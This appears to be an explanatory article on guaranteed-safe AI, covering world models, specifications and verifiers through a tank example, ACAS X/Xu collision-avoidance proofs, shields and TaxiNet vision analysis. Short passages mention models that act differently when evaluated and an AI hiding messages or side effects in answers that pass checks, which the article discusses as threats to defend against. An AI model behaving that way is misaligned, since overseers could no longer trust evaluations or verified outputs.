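# How the world model, safety specification and verifier fit together in guaranteed-safe AI

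## The three parts and how they fit together

Guaranteed-safe AI is a family of proposals for AI systems that come with a quantitative safety guarantee, which is either a proof that the system's effects stay within bounds people wrote down beforehand or a proven limit on the probability that they don't. Three components produce the guarantee. A world model is a mathematical description of what may happen in the world as a result of the AI's actions. A safety specification is a mathematical statement of which outcomes are acceptable, in terms of the world model's variables. A verifier is a procedure that establishes or checks whether what the AI proposes meets the specification under the model. The position paper *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) introduced the name and the definition. Its seventeen authors include Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, and several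 of the seventeen had been pursuing similar research agendas separately.

Dalrymple and colleagues start from the weakness of testing. Developers judge a large AI model mainly by trying to provoke bad behaviour and patching what they find. This can reveal failures but can't show that none remain. Dalrymple and colleagues recall that evaluators spent months on ChatGPT, yet users got round its safety measures within a day of its release. Test results also apply only to conditions that resemble the test, and a capable system may notice the difference. According to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), a release announcing an expert review that Bengio chairs, some models can now tell an evaluation from real deployment and change their behaviour accordingly.

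The position paper's main comparison is with bridges. About a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade; once engineers understood the theory, the failure rate fell below 0.4 per cent per decade. They managed this without machine-checked proofs, so the comparison supports explicit models better than it supports verifiers. Research agendas nonetheless include the approach. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) lists it under "guaranteed safety by design" but warns that sound models of this kind remain hard to construct. *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis v2*, from the British research funding agency ARIA, still describes the programme's work in terms of models, specifications and proof certificates.

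### The parts in plain words

For example, a factory might have a storage tank with a pump that empties it. Water runs in at a rate that nobody fully controls. Software, perhaps a neural network trained to save electricity, reads a gauge and controls when the pump runs. The owner will accept at most a 0.05 chance of overflow in a ten-hour shift.

The world model here describes how the water level moves with the inflow and the pump, how often the pump fails to start, and how far the gauge can be off. The specification is the owner's requirement that the probability of the water passing the rim within ten hours be at most 0.05. The verifier takes the model, the specification and the software's policy (the rule for choosing actions based on what it has observed) and works out how large the chance of overflow could be. If that chance is at most 0.05, the policy goes into service. Ideally the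 verifier also produces a certificate, a proof or similar object that lets a much simpler program confirm the result. Control engineers have long worked this way, analysing a controller together with the physical system it steers.

"World model" has a looser sense in current AI research. In Stanford HAI's *The World Model and Spatial Intelligence Era*, it means a system, typically a learned simulator, that predicts how an environment will change in response to an action. Dalrymple and colleagues allow simulators but put trained black-box ones at level 1 on a scale of world models from 0 to 5. Models that human experts have fully audited are at level 3, and models with a proof that they soundly abstract the laws of physics are at level 4.

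A formal model does not have to be precise. Engineers can give an event a probability if they know how often it happens. Otherwise they can use nondeterminism, which means leaving a choice open without giving it probabilities, so that a proof must cover every option. For example, if a worker might open a second inlet valve at any moment, the model can allow it at any moment. The aim is a sound overapproximation, which is a model that allows everything the real system can do, and possibly more. *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the position paper's co-authors, gives the example of a model that puts a temperature somewhere below 50 degrees and leaves the exact value open. That bound is enough to prove that nothing boils.

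This kind of imprecision can rule out good options, as the same reply acknowledges. It suggests that we could guarantee a virus cannot infect people without simulating a human body, by comparing each of the virus's proteins with each protein on the surface of human cells and ruling out any pair that could let the virus in. This check errs on the safe side, so it would also block some useful gene therapies. The looser an overapproximating model is, the more good options it rules out.

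The position paper's definition sets one condition for each part. The specification should encode society's criteria for acceptable risk, preferably after collective deliberation. The verifier must provide a quantitative guarantee that the system satisfies the specification with respect to the model. The model has by far the most demanding condition, which is that it should cover all future effects of the AI system and its environment that are relevant to the specification, overapproximating them where feasible.

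### The formal definition

An appendix to the position paper restates all this as mathematics. Let A be a set of actions, S a set of world states and O a set of observations. Write Δ(X) for the probability distributions over a set X, and P(X) for the collection of its subsets. Then:

- A policy π : (O × A)\* × O → Δ(A) takes the record of past observations and actions, together with the latest observation, and returns a probability distribution over the next action.
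- A world model m : S × A → P(Δ(O × S)) takes a state and an action and returns a set of probability distributions over the next observation and the next state.
- A safety specification ψ : Π × M → [0, 1] gives a number between 0 and 1 for every policy in Π, the set of all policies, and every model in M, the set of all models.
- A verifier V_ψ : Π × M → P([0, 1]) computes or estimates that number, and returns a set of values.

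A guaranteed-safe AI system is the tuple ⟨π, m, ψ, V_ψ⟩, where V_ψ(π, m) lies in some permissible set.

The types alone show several features of the design. The model returns a set of distributions, which allows it to represent nondeterminism; an ordinary probabilistic model is the special case in which the set has one member. The policy receives only observations, not the state itself, so a model of the tank can include a gauge that gives wrong readings. The specification's value depends on both the policy and the model, so calling a controller safe has no meaning in this scheme unless a model is named.

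The definition leaves open what the number between 0 and 1 measures. For the tank, let ψ(π, m) be the highest probability of overflow within ten hours that the model allows under the policy. The permissible values are then those from 0 to 0.05. The verifier returns a set, so presumably every value in it must be permissible. The words "computes or estimates" also admit verifiers whose answers may be too low. Dalrymple and colleagues handle this with a separate scale from 0 to 10 that puts ad hoc testing at level 1 and a sound bound, which the true probability cannot exceed, at level 9. They count only levels 8 and above as strong guarantees.

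A footnote extends the definition to verifiers that never finish but produce "increasingly accurate estimates" over time t. The printed condition is V_ψ(π, m, t) ⊆ V_ψ(π, m, t′) whenever t ≤ t′. Under this condition, the set of candidate values can never shrink, so the estimates can't become more precise. The inclusion is almost certainly reversed, and the later set should sit inside the earlier one. A verifier working on the tank might then return the interval from 0 to 0.2 after a minute, 0 to 0.08 after an hour and 0 to 0.03 after a day. The operator can stop as soon as the whole interval is below 0.05, because every later interval will lie inside it.

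### The tank with numbers

Suppose that, under a given controller, the model limits the chance of overflow in any one hour to 0.003, whatever happened in earlier hours. The probability of no overflow is then at least 0.997 for each hour and at least 0.997¹⁰ = 0.9704 for ten hours. The chance of an overflow during the ten hours is therefore at most 1 − 0.9704 = 0.0296, which is below 0.05, so the verifier accepts. Multiplying the hourly probabilities doesn't require the hours to be independent, because the 0.003 limit holds whatever happened before.

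A second controller saves more electricity by letting the tank fill higher before it starts the pump, and its hourly limit is 0.006. The same calculation gives 1 − 0.994¹⁰ = 0.0584, so the verifier rejects the controller. The controller may still be safe, because 0.006 is an upper limit and a finer model of the inflow might lower it enough for the controller to pass.

Both results are about the model. The reply to sceptics quotes Andrew Dickson's objection that proofs of this sort "will not be guarantees about the world itself". Dalrymple and colleagues answer that the calculation can include uncertainty about the model. In a simple case they give, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, and a policy provably satisfies a specification over n steps in the model, then the policy satisfies the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ.

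The formula applies when the specification always holds in the model. The tank's specification allows some risk of overflow even when the model is right, so the two risks must be added. If the model has a 0.001 chance of failing each hour, its chance of failing within ten hours is 1 − 0.999¹⁰ = 0.00996. A real overflow requires either that the model failed at some point, or that it stayed correct and the tank overflowed in a way it already allowed for. The total risk is therefore at most 0.0296 + 0.00996 = 0.0396, or about 0.040, and the first controller still passes. Multiplying the two survival chances gives a slightly lower figure, 0.0393, but this also requires assuming that the hourly limit of 0.003 holds when counting only the runs in which the model has not failed.

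A general theorem supports this way of adding model error. In *On the Relationship between Bisimulation and Trace Equivalence*, Bian and Abate (2017) proved that if the single steps of two probabilistic models match up to an error of ε, the probability of any property over k steps differs between the models by at most 1 − (1 − ε)ᵏ, and that no smaller bound holds in general. For the narrower question of reaching a bad state within k steps, *A Spectrum of Approximate Probabilistic Bisimulations* (2024) gives a bound that adds at most ε per step, which for the tank is again 0.0396.

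The weak point is the 0.001, which doesn't come from a proof. Somebody has to estimate it from experience with the model. Treating it as a rate per hour is also an assumption, which suits a fault that can occur at any time, such as a burst pipe that the model leaves out. But if the engineers overstated the pump's capacity, the model is wrong in every hour of every shift. A one per cent chance that they did adds 0.01 to the bound, however short the shift is.

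For errors that accumulate, the length of the run matters a good deal. On the model alone, the first controller could run for 17 hours before its bound passed 0.05, but with the model error included, it could run for only 12. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest deploying a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or moves to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. This makes each proof easier, but the risk still builds up over repeated periods. A controller that only just meets a limit of 0.05 per shift could have a chance of overflow as high as 0.64 over twenty shifts. An owner who cares about the risk over a month should therefore write a specification that covers the whole month.

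### Why inputs and outputs are not enough

Writing rules for the controller directly, without the model, would be simpler. For example, a rule might require the controller to order the pump on whenever the gauge reads above 80 per cent. A verifier can check this rule by examining the software alone, since the rule refers only to the software's inputs and outputs.

The rule does not cover the water itself, so the controller can obey it perfectly while the tank overflows, for example because the gauge has stuck at 40 per cent or the pump's motor has burnt out. A proof that the controller's commands keep the tank from overflowing needs premises about gauges, motors and inflow. Those premises are a world model, whether or not anyone calls them that. Dalrymple and colleagues distinguish input-output relations from input-outcome relations, and say that a verifier without a world model can handle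 only the former.

A safety specification needs a more detailed world model when the outcomes it covers depend on more of the world outside the system. One of the position paper's examples is translating a program from C into Rust. The new program must behave as the old one did and lack certain security holes, so the world model only has to state what inputs the program may receive and what an attacker can do. A specification that a chatbot never give harmful advice would need a very detailed world model, because whether advice does harm depends on the reader's circumstances and on much else outside the conversation.

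### What each part takes from the others

The components rely on one another in different ways, and the failures differ accordingly.

| Component | What it depends on | How the dependence can fail in the tank |
|---|---|---|
| Safety specification | The model has the variables the specification mentions | The owner wants to limit damage to the floor below, and the model has only a water level |
| World model | It covers every effect and every cause that bears on the specification | Rain comes in through a roof hatch, and the model counts only the inlet pipe |
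| Verifier | The model and the specification are both right, since it checks neither | The proof is flawless for a tank of 10,000 litres, and the real one holds 9,000 |
| AI that proposes the policy | Nothing: the guarantee does not rest on its honesty or competence | A reckless controller fails the check, unless one of the failures above lets it through |

The first dependence creates a trade-off in how abstract the model's states should be. Dalrymple and colleagues note that more abstract states can make a specification easier to write and a proof easier to find, but may make the predictions less accurate. Some specifications also need variables that no instrument measures. The position paper mentions, for example, how a group of wise people would judge an outcome if asked. A model can contain a variable with that label, but no proof inside the model can establish whether the variable represents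 what the label suggests.

Evidence on the second dependence is discouraging for anyone who hopes AI can write the models unaided. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning* (2026), language models turned descriptions of situations into formal models. Of 135 models of games, 134 passed a mechanical audit, meaning they were well-formed and usable, but only 28 matched the reference model exactly. The language models tended to invent structure when modelling games, while most of them left out necessary structure when modelling open-ended situations. Omission is the more dangerous error because a proof cannot cover an effect that is missing from the model. According to the study, a correct planner cannot make up for a faulty model. The cases were small and discrete, and human validation was incomplete, so we can conclude little from the figures about engineers modelling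 a physical plant, but they do show that passing a mechanical audit is poor evidence that a model is faithful.

People are the hardest thing for the world model to cover. A commenter under *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* asked how anyone would produce a sound overapproximation of human psychology, given that the approach is meant for AI systems capable of exploiting that psychology. The post concedes much of this point. It describes the method as best suited to domains with a solid scientific understanding and without dominant chaotic dynamics, such as electrical grids and supply chains, and as unpromising for chatbots. The tank is the kind of system the method suits.

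The third dependence makes the world model and the specification part of the trusted base, which is everything that must be right for a guarantee to hold but that the proof does not check. The fourth is the reason to accept this burden. For Dalrymple and colleagues, a valid proof is enough, regardless of how the AI was made or whether anyone can interpret its workings. *Containment Verification* (2026) takes this to its limit with a proof that treats the AI as a procedure that may return any action. By contrast, when an AI model judges behaviour by its own reading of a written rule, the guarantee is only as good as that model's judgement.

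A system that searches hard for a policy that passes will also tend to find policies that pass because of a mistake in the model or the specification, so a stronger AI needs more accurate versions of both. A proof also constrains only what the specification mentions. Critics have suggested that a clever AI could hide messages or side effects in the details of an answer that passes every check. The reply to sceptics proposes proving that the answer is unique as well as correct. The AI can then only give the answer or decline, so its choice carries at most one bit of information. If 1,024 different pump schedules would all pass, the choice among them can carry ten bits. Many practical tasks have many acceptable answers, so this proof will often be impossible, and the post proposes a cap on the hidden capacity as a weaker substitute.

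### Checking a policy once, or every output

In the formal definition, the verifier checks a whole policy before the controller starts work, considering everything the controller might do in any situation. Elsewhere, the position paper describes verifying the AI's outputs, with the AI cut off from the world except through outputs the verifier has approved. The difference matters a great deal for a long series of actions, but hardly at all for a one-off product such as a translated program.

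Checking each action means that nobody has to analyse a large neural network, only the command it has just issued. Researchers in reinforcement learning, where software agents learn by trial and error, call a program that does this a shield. It sits between the agent and the environment and uses a model to block or replace unsafe actions. If the specification is that a bad state must never occur, checking one action at a time is enough to guarantee this. The shield permits an action only if every state it can lead to is one from which the agent can stay safe indefinitely. If the system starts in such a state, it remains in one.

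When safety is probabilistic, however, no shield can both keep the total risk within a limit and leave every safe policy alone. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) proved this in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. (An MDP, or Markov decision process, is a standard model in which each action leads to the next state with known probabilities.) In their counterexample, a fair coin sends the agent to one of two states, each of which offers a harmless action and a fatal one. The limit on the risk of disaster is 0.5. A policy that takes the fatal action in only one of the states is within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both is certain to end in disaster. When the agent reaches one state, the shield has no information about what the agent would have done in the other. It must therefore either block the fatal action, even when the policy is safe, or risk permitting an unsafe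 policy.

The tank is a simpler example of this problem. A shield that allows any action with an hourly overflow risk of up to 0.006 would approve every move of the second controller, whose ten-hour risk may reach 0.0584. Lowering the cap to 0.0051 keeps the total under 0.05, provided some action always meets the cap. But it also blocks a controller that runs a risk of 0.02 in one hour and almost none in the other nine. To tell such cases apart, a shield has to track the risk already taken. Heck and colleagues show that whether an action is acceptable can depend on the history before it.

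Shields with simple thresholds are still useful. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports experiments in a grid world with patches of lava, where software used a model to compute the risk of every action in every state and masked the actions above a threshold. With thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001, agents learned the task early and fell into the lava only a few times. An agent without a shield also reached a reasonable score, but kept falling in throughout training. Users of the software never have to write or look at the model. This is convenient, but it also means that the mask may depend on a model nobody has examined.

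A system can also combine the two kinds of checking. *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs* (2025) proves safety in advance for any controller whose acceleration commands each pass two tests. The command must lie within the vehicle's limits, and after one more control period at that acceleration, the vehicle must still be able to brake to a halt before the point it must not pass. At run time, a small program checks each command against these two inequalities, which takes very little computation. Braking is always permitted, so the learning agent always has an allowed action.

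## Aircraft collision avoidance as the engineering template

In control engineering, the plant is the physical system to be steered, and the controller is whatever steers it. A specification states what the plant must or must not do. In a closed loop, the controller repeatedly reads the plant's state and issues a command that changes it. Closed-loop verification analyses plant and controller together over the whole run. Guaranteed-safe AI has much the same structure. The equations for the plant are a world model, the controller is a policy, and the specification is a safety specification if it concerns the plant. The verifier is a theorem prover, or a program that computes which states the loop can reach.

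Aircraft collision avoidance is a useful example because different researchers have analysed the same controller with and without the plant (the physical system it controls), and their results look very different.

### The ACAS X model

The US Federal Aviation Administration set out to develop ACAS X as a successor to the collision alarms on airliners. The system tracks a nearby aircraft, the intruder, and advises the pilot of its own aircraft, the ownship, to climb, descend or keep the vertical speed within some range. The advice comes from a large table that scores each possible advisory in each situation. The designers computed the scores by optimisation, with a heavy penalty for a near collision and a small one for disturbing the pilot. The table therefore trades some safety for fewer alarms, and the way it is built does not guarantee that a particular advisory is safe.

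Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, worked out when the advice is safe. A near mid-air collision, in their definition, happens when two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. The intruder must therefore stay out of a flat cylinder around the ownship. In the simplest version of the model, the aircraft fly head-on. Let r be the horizontal distance between them, r_v the closing speed, h the intruder's height above the ownship, v the ownship's vertical speed relative to the intruder, and a the ownship's vertical acceleration. The plant is then three equations:

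r′ = −r_v,  h′ = −v,  v′ = a

The specification is that at every moment the horizontal distance |r| between the aircraft is more than 500 feet or the vertical distance |h| is more than 100 feet, so the aircraft must stay outside a cylinder centered on the intruder. The model makes the strong assumption that the closing speed and the intruder's vertical speed are constant. Its assumption that the aircraft fly head-on is weaker, because any encounter between aircraft on straight horizontal courses reduces to a head-on one with a narrower cylinder.

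ACAS X only gives advice, so the model has to include the pilot's response. It allows the pilot a delay of five seconds before complying with most advisories, and three seconds for one that strengthens earlier advice. During the delay, the pilot may accelerate up or down at any rate up to a limit, usually g/2 (half the acceleration of gravity). After the delay, the pilot must accelerate in the advised direction at g/4 or more (g/3 for strengthened advice) until the aircraft reaches the advised vertical speed. The model assigns no probabilities to these responses, so the proof has to cover every response within the limits.

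*Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which reuses ACAS X as a case study, gives the safety theorem in a compact form. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) writes it as:

(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)\*] nocol

Here L is a test of whether an advisory is safe in the current state, and init is a short list of conditions on the constants. The square brackets contain a loop in which ACAS X either keeps its advisory or picks a new one that passes L, the pilot chooses an acceleration, and the aircraft move. By the theorem, if L holds at the start, no near collision occurs however often the loop repeats. The controller in the theorem may pick any advisory that passes L, so the proof covers every controller that picks only such advisories. It applies to the real ACAS X only if the system's table never picks an advisory that fails L.

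### How the safe regions work

To find L for a climb advisory, Jeannin and colleagues used the weakest response the model allows. The ownship accelerates upwards at exactly g/4, tracing a parabola, and then climbs in a straight line at exactly the advised speed. Any other compliant response keeps the ownship on or above this path, so the intruder is safe if it is below or to the side of the cylinder at every point on the path. They used the theorem prover KeYmaera X to prove the theorem with L in this form. They then rewrote L as plain inequalities that a computer can evaluate quickly, and proved the two forms equivalent.

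The safe distance depends heavily on what the model assumes about the pilot. Suppose an intruder at the ownship's height is closing at 200 feet per second, and ACAS X advises a climb of at least 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. A pilot who immediately accelerates upwards at g/4 is 100 feet higher after 5.6 seconds, so the advisory is safe if the intruder is more than about 1,610 feet away. If the pilot first flies level for five seconds, the safe distance grows to about 2,610 feet. But the model also allows the pilot to accelerate downwards at g/2 during those five seconds. The aircraft then needs almost 45 seconds to get 100 feet above its starting height, and the safe distance becomes about 9,440 feet. Most of this distance allows for a dive that few pilots would make, and Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge that such worst cases may be unrealistic.

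The original conference paper, *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, by Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues, was also too cautious because it required each advisory to be safe even if the pilot followed it forever. The engineers developing ACAS X objected that the system often starts with mild advice and strengthens it only if the danger grows. The later paper therefore adds a weaker test, under which an advisory is "safeable" if it is safe or if a later advisory can still make it safe.

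### What the real table did

Jeannin and colleagues then checked run 13, a version of the actual table. It holds scores for about 648 billion combinations of height, speed, distance, angle and previous advisory, and checking them took a cluster of ten machines about eight days. They counted a state as a counterexample if the table's advisory failed the test but another advisory would have passed.

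The strict test produced about 15 billion counterexamples among roughly 196 billion states in which ACAS X had previously detected no conflict. When the team ran some of these encounters on the full system, later advisories resolved many of them. The safeable test reduced the number to between 32 million and 899 million across the whole table, depending on the assumed delay and acceleration. These counts are a poor measure of danger because passing a test is sufficient for safety but not necessary, so an advisory can fail and still be harmless. The counts also exclude states where no advisory passes, of which there were between 11 and 14 billion, so assuming a slower pilot can lower the count by adding to these states.

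One counterexample begins with the intruder 4,000 feet away and 600 feet above, closing at 200 feet per second. The ownship is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute and the intruder is descending at 1,500. If both carry on, the ownship climbs through the intruder's altitude well before they meet and passes 560 feet above it. The table's advice was "do not climb". A pilot who obeys at once and levels off at g/4 ends up about 30 feet below the intruder as they pass, unless ACAS X changes its advice in time.

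The safeable test found a different kind of trap. Two aircraft were descending about 300 feet apart vertically and closing slowly, and the table advised the ownship to maintain its descent of 2,000 feet per minute. ACAS X can advise a descent of at most 2,500 feet per minute, and that increase was too small for the ownship to escape. Advising the pilot not to descend would have kept an escape possible.

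ACAS X's developers had already found the "do not climb" problem by simulation and were correcting it. The comparison did not verify the controller, because it assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft and checked only the states stored in the table, while the real system interpolates between them. Jeannin and colleagues call the comparison a thorough test, whereas their proof establishes that any controller whose advice always passes L is safe in the model.

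### What Reluplex proved about the neural version

ACAS Xu is the variant for unmanned aircraft, and it issues turns instead of climbs and descents. Its table needed more than 2 gigabytes of memory, a concern for certified avionics, so researchers trained 45 small neural networks to imitate the table using less than 3 megabytes. The networks receive the distance and bearing of the intruder, its relative heading and the speeds of both aircraft. Each network covers one of five previous advisories and one of nine values for the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation. Each has 300 hidden units and scores five advisories: clear of conflict, or a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right.

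Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) developed Reluplex, a method for proving facts about such networks. Each hidden unit outputs its input if that is positive and zero otherwise. If we know which units are positive, the whole network becomes a linear function, and standard linear programming can check it. But 300 units give 2³⁰⁰ combinations. Reluplex delays these choices while it searches for an input that breaks the property. It lets units temporarily violate their rule, repairs them one by one, and splits into separate cases only when a unit needs repeated repair. Splitting on about a tenth of the units was often enough to settle the rest. If the search finds no input that breaks the property, the property holds for every input in the region.

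Katz and colleagues checked ten properties. One was that the network never outputs "clear of conflict" when the intruder is directly ahead and coming closer, and this held for all 42 networks they checked. Another, checked on a single network, was that it advises a strong right turn when the intruder is near and approaching from the left, and this also held. They ran 171 checks in total, each testing one property on one network. Reluplex proved the property in 130, found a violation in 36 and ran out of time on 5. Thirty-five of the violations concerned one property and turned out to be acceptable, because the networks have a strong bias towards repeating their last advisory. The other revealed a mismatch with the original table, which the developers planned to fix by retraining. The proofs are not quite certain, because Reluplex used floating-point arithmetic and rounding errors could in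 principle produce a wrong answer.

### Two aircraft in the loop

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, added the plant. Each aircraft has a position (x, y), a constant speed s and a heading θ, and moves according to:

x′ = s cos θ,  y′ = s sin θ

The ownship's heading changes at the rate the networks last commanded, and they issue a new command every second. The intruder flies straight. Sensors are perfect, and the ownship follows each command instantly and exactly. These assumptions favour the controller, so a failure under them can't be caused by noise or a slow response. The specification is that no encounter starting outside the system's 60,760-foot range ends with the aircraft less than 500 feet apart horizontally with no vertical separation.

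Bak and Tran's verifier works backwards from the collision. It divides the forbidden states into small pieces and computes exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier. It then runs the networks on those earlier states to check whether they would have given the command that leads to the collision. It keeps the states where they would have, and repeats the search from those, going back another second each time. If no states remain, the system is safe. If the search reaches the edge of the range, it has found a path to a collision. To keep the number of network runs finite, Bak and Tran rounded the state to a grid before passing it to the networks. They then replayed every collision path on the original networks without rounding.

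An attempt to prove safety for all permitted speeds required checking 1,267,200 pieces. The search usually found a collision in less than a minute, and the same collision occurred with the original networks.

In one of these encounters, the ownship flies at 140 feet per second and the intruder approaches from the left at 1,113. The networks command a right turn as soon as the intruder comes into range and continue to command right turns, with strong ones for the last ten seconds. The aircraft still come within 309 feet of each other. Bak and Tran suggest a longer range might give the ownship time to escape.

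In a second, more worrying encounter, the intruder comes from behind at 1,100 feet per second while the ownship flies at 114. If neither turned, they would pass about 4,300 feet apart. But the networks command a right turn for almost a minute. The ownship turns nearly 90 degrees, into the intruder's path, and the distance between them falls to 254 feet.

Random simulation rarely finds such cases. Bak and Tran ran batches of 1.5 million simulated encounters under the same assumptions. An average batch contained 17 collisions when both aircraft were at the same height, but only 0.07, or roughly one collision in every fourteen batches, when they started at different heights. The simulations also missed whole regions of the problem. At equal heights, the fastest ownship in any simulated collision flew at 452 feet per second, while the backward search found a collision at 882.

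The method can also prove safety. With the ownship limited to speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second, it checked 3.7 million cases in 32 minutes and found no path to a collision. This proof covers the networks with rounded inputs, so an operator who wanted the guarantee would also have to round the inputs. The method also checks positions only once a second, and two aircraft approaching at a combined 2,400 feet per second can cross the 1,000-foot-wide forbidden zone between checks. Bak and Tran note that standard techniques could extend the analysis to continuous time by enlarging the sets of states. The collisions they found are still valid without this extension, because each near miss occurs at a checked moment.

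### Why the network proofs could not rule out the collisions

The two specifications have different forms. Write N for the networks, s for the state of both aircraft and c for a command. An input-output specification of the kind Katz and colleagues checked is:

For every s in some region, N(s) is an allowed command.

The outcome specification that Bak and Tran checked is:

For every permitted starting state s₀ and every number of steps k, the state s_k is not a collision, where c_k = N(s_k, c_{k−1}) and s_{k+1} = F(s_k, c_k).

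F is the plant, which turns a command into the aircraft's next positions. The input-output specification does not include F, just as the rule about the tank's gauge did not include the water. But whether the aircraft collide depends on F and on dozens of successive commands.

The intruder was never directly ahead at any recorded second of either encounter, so the property about intruders ahead did not apply. When the intruder came from the left, the networks turned right, much as the other property requires, but the ownship was too slow. During the chase from behind, no single weak right turn was an obvious mistake, and the damage came from turning the same way for more than fifty seconds.

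The opposite mismatch also occurs. Thirty-five networks violated a property that Katz and colleagues had written, but people who understood the system judged the behaviour acceptable.

An input-output specification can support a stronger guarantee if it is derived from a model of the plant. The test L, for example, uses only the current state and the proposed advisory, but Jeannin and colleagues derived it from the equations of motion and proved that obeying it prevents collisions. Katz and colleagues suggested combining their method, Reluplex, with this work, so that a proof about the networks would become a proof about the aircraft. That would take some effort, because the safe regions are for climbs and descents, while ACAS Xu advises turns. The regions' boundaries also include parabolas, and Reluplex handles only linear conditions. If the two were combined, the world model would be built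 into the specification, and the guarantee would depend on it just as much.

### How large a controller can tools now verify?

Since about 2019, the developers of closed-loop verification tools have compared them in a yearly exercise called ARCH-COMP. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues, 2026) describes the eighth round for neural controllers, which ran four tools on the same twelve problems as in 2025. Most such tools work forwards in time. From a set of possible states, they compute a set guaranteed to contain every command the network could give, then a set guaranteed to contain every state the plant could reach before the next command. Each set is somewhat too large, and the excess can build up until the tool can no longer rule out a collision that would never happen.

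The controllers are small. A cruise controller has five layers of 20 neurons, and the task is to check whether the car keeps a safe distance for five seconds after the car in front brakes. The controller for a simple vehicle that steers towards a target has a single hidden layer of 500 neurons. The vehicle's starting position can vary by only 0.05 units in each direction, and the run lasts ten seconds. A descendant of ACAS X uses nine networks, each with five hidden layers of 20 neurons. The organisers set these problems, so they indicate the scale at which the field works, not the largest controller anyone has verified. But Sasaki and colleagues also write that methods for checking networks still cannot handle very large ones, and that reasoning about a network inside a physical system remains a key challenge.

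The difficulty of verifying a neural controller depends on more than the number of neurons. Bak and Tran's method only runs the network, so the network's size hardly matters, but each additional input multiplies the number of grid points. The result also depends on the range of conditions. With the speeds fixed at 200 and 185 feet per second, their method proved the rounded system safe in about a minute, but over the full range of speeds the system was unsafe. A claim to have verified a neural controller therefore means little unless it includes the starting states, the length of the run and the equations of the plant.

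Even the equations can differ between tools applied to the same problem. One of the four tools, immrax, models the controller as acting continuously, but the benchmark controllers issue a command and hold it until the next sample. The immrax result therefore applies to a slightly different closed-loop system.

### What the template leaves to others

The aircraft work gives guaranteed-safe AI a clear way to state assumptions and learn from failed proofs. The pilot's delay and acceleration appear as symbols in the safe regions, so engineers can insert new values without proving the theorem again. A failed check can produce a specific encounter, which engineers can replay to decide whether to change the controller's range, its choice of commands or an assumption about the plant.

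ACAS X uses equations that people already trusted to predict where an aircraft will be a second later from its position, speed and acceleration. The intruder's intentions are harder to predict. Bak and Tran point out that an intruder faster than the ownship can defeat the system if it manoeuvres to do so. A model that allowed the intruder every possible manoeuvre would therefore reject controllers that work well in ordinary traffic, while a model in which it always flies straight gives no protection when it turns. *Formally Verified Next-generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2022) uses hybrid games, which combine continuous motion with the choices of opposing players. These represent an opponent better, but someone still has to decide which moves the opponent can make.

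For a hospital or an electricity market, engineers may not know which variables would be enough to predict the next step. The template shows where a world model has to go and what a verifier would do with it, but not how to find one. It also leaves out most of the problem of measurement. Both analyses of ACAS Xu give the controller the intruder's distance and bearing as numbers. If the controller had only a camera, the plant would have to include how the scene produces an image, which no short equation can describe.

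## Tying a specification to what a taxiing aircraft's camera can measure

A safety specification for a taxiing aircraft might require it to stay within 8 metres of the taxiway's centre line. If the aircraft's only sensor is a camera, the controller receives only pixels, so something has to connect those pixels to the distance in the specification. Grounding is the link between a variable in the specification and the thing in the world it should stand for.

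Boeing's experimental system for steering aircraft along taxiways uses a neural network called TaxiNet. From each camera image, TaxiNet estimates the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres and its angle to the line in degrees. A controller steers by these estimates, but the specification concerns the aircraft's true distance from the line.

### Replacing the camera with a table of errors

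In *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems*, Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023) treated the camera and the network as a single component that turns the true state into an estimate, and measured how often each estimate occurs. This let them avoid modeling how a scene produces an image.

They divided the aircraft's position into five bands (centre, left, far left, right and far right) and its heading into three (straight, left and right). They then ran TaxiNet on 11,108 images for which they knew the true position and heading. If C[s, s′] is the number of images of state s that the network classified as s′, the estimated probability of that answer is:

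α(s, s′) = C[s, s′] / (number of images of state s)

In 7,035 images, the aircraft was heading straight. TaxiNet classified 4,748 correctly, 2,139 as heading left and 148 as heading right, which gives probabilities of 0.675, 0.304 and 0.021. Overall, it chose the correct position band in 62 per cent of images and the correct heading in 70 per cent. It confused the two sides of the line in only 8 of the 7,024 images taken when the aircraft was off-centre.

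The table stays the same size however large the network is, and engineers don't have to specify what a centre line looks like in pixels. Dalrymple and colleagues recommend this system-level approach for cars too, because engineers can often define a collision even when they can't define correct object recognition.

In the rest of the model, the controller steers the aircraft straight, left or right at each step according to the estimates, and a short list of rules gives the aircraft's next position and heading. For instance, an aircraft that points right and goes straight drifts one band to the right. A program called PRISM then computes the probability that the closed loop ever takes the aircraft more than 8 metres from the line or turns it more than 35 degrees.

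### The chance of leaving the taxiway

Păsăreanu and colleagues plot these probabilities as curves, but their tables are simple enough to work out the first few steps by hand. The aircraft starts on the centre line, heading straight. Each move shifts it by at most one band, so it can leave the taxiway within three moves only if every move takes it outwards. On the right-hand side, the probabilities are:

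| Controller's mistake | Without image check | With image check |
|---|---|---|
| Steers right from the centre line | 0.266 | 0.237 |
| Goes straight when right of the line and pointing right | 0.199 | 0.149 |
| Goes straight when far right and pointing right | 0.172 | 0.111 |
| All three in succession | 0.0091 | 0.0039 |

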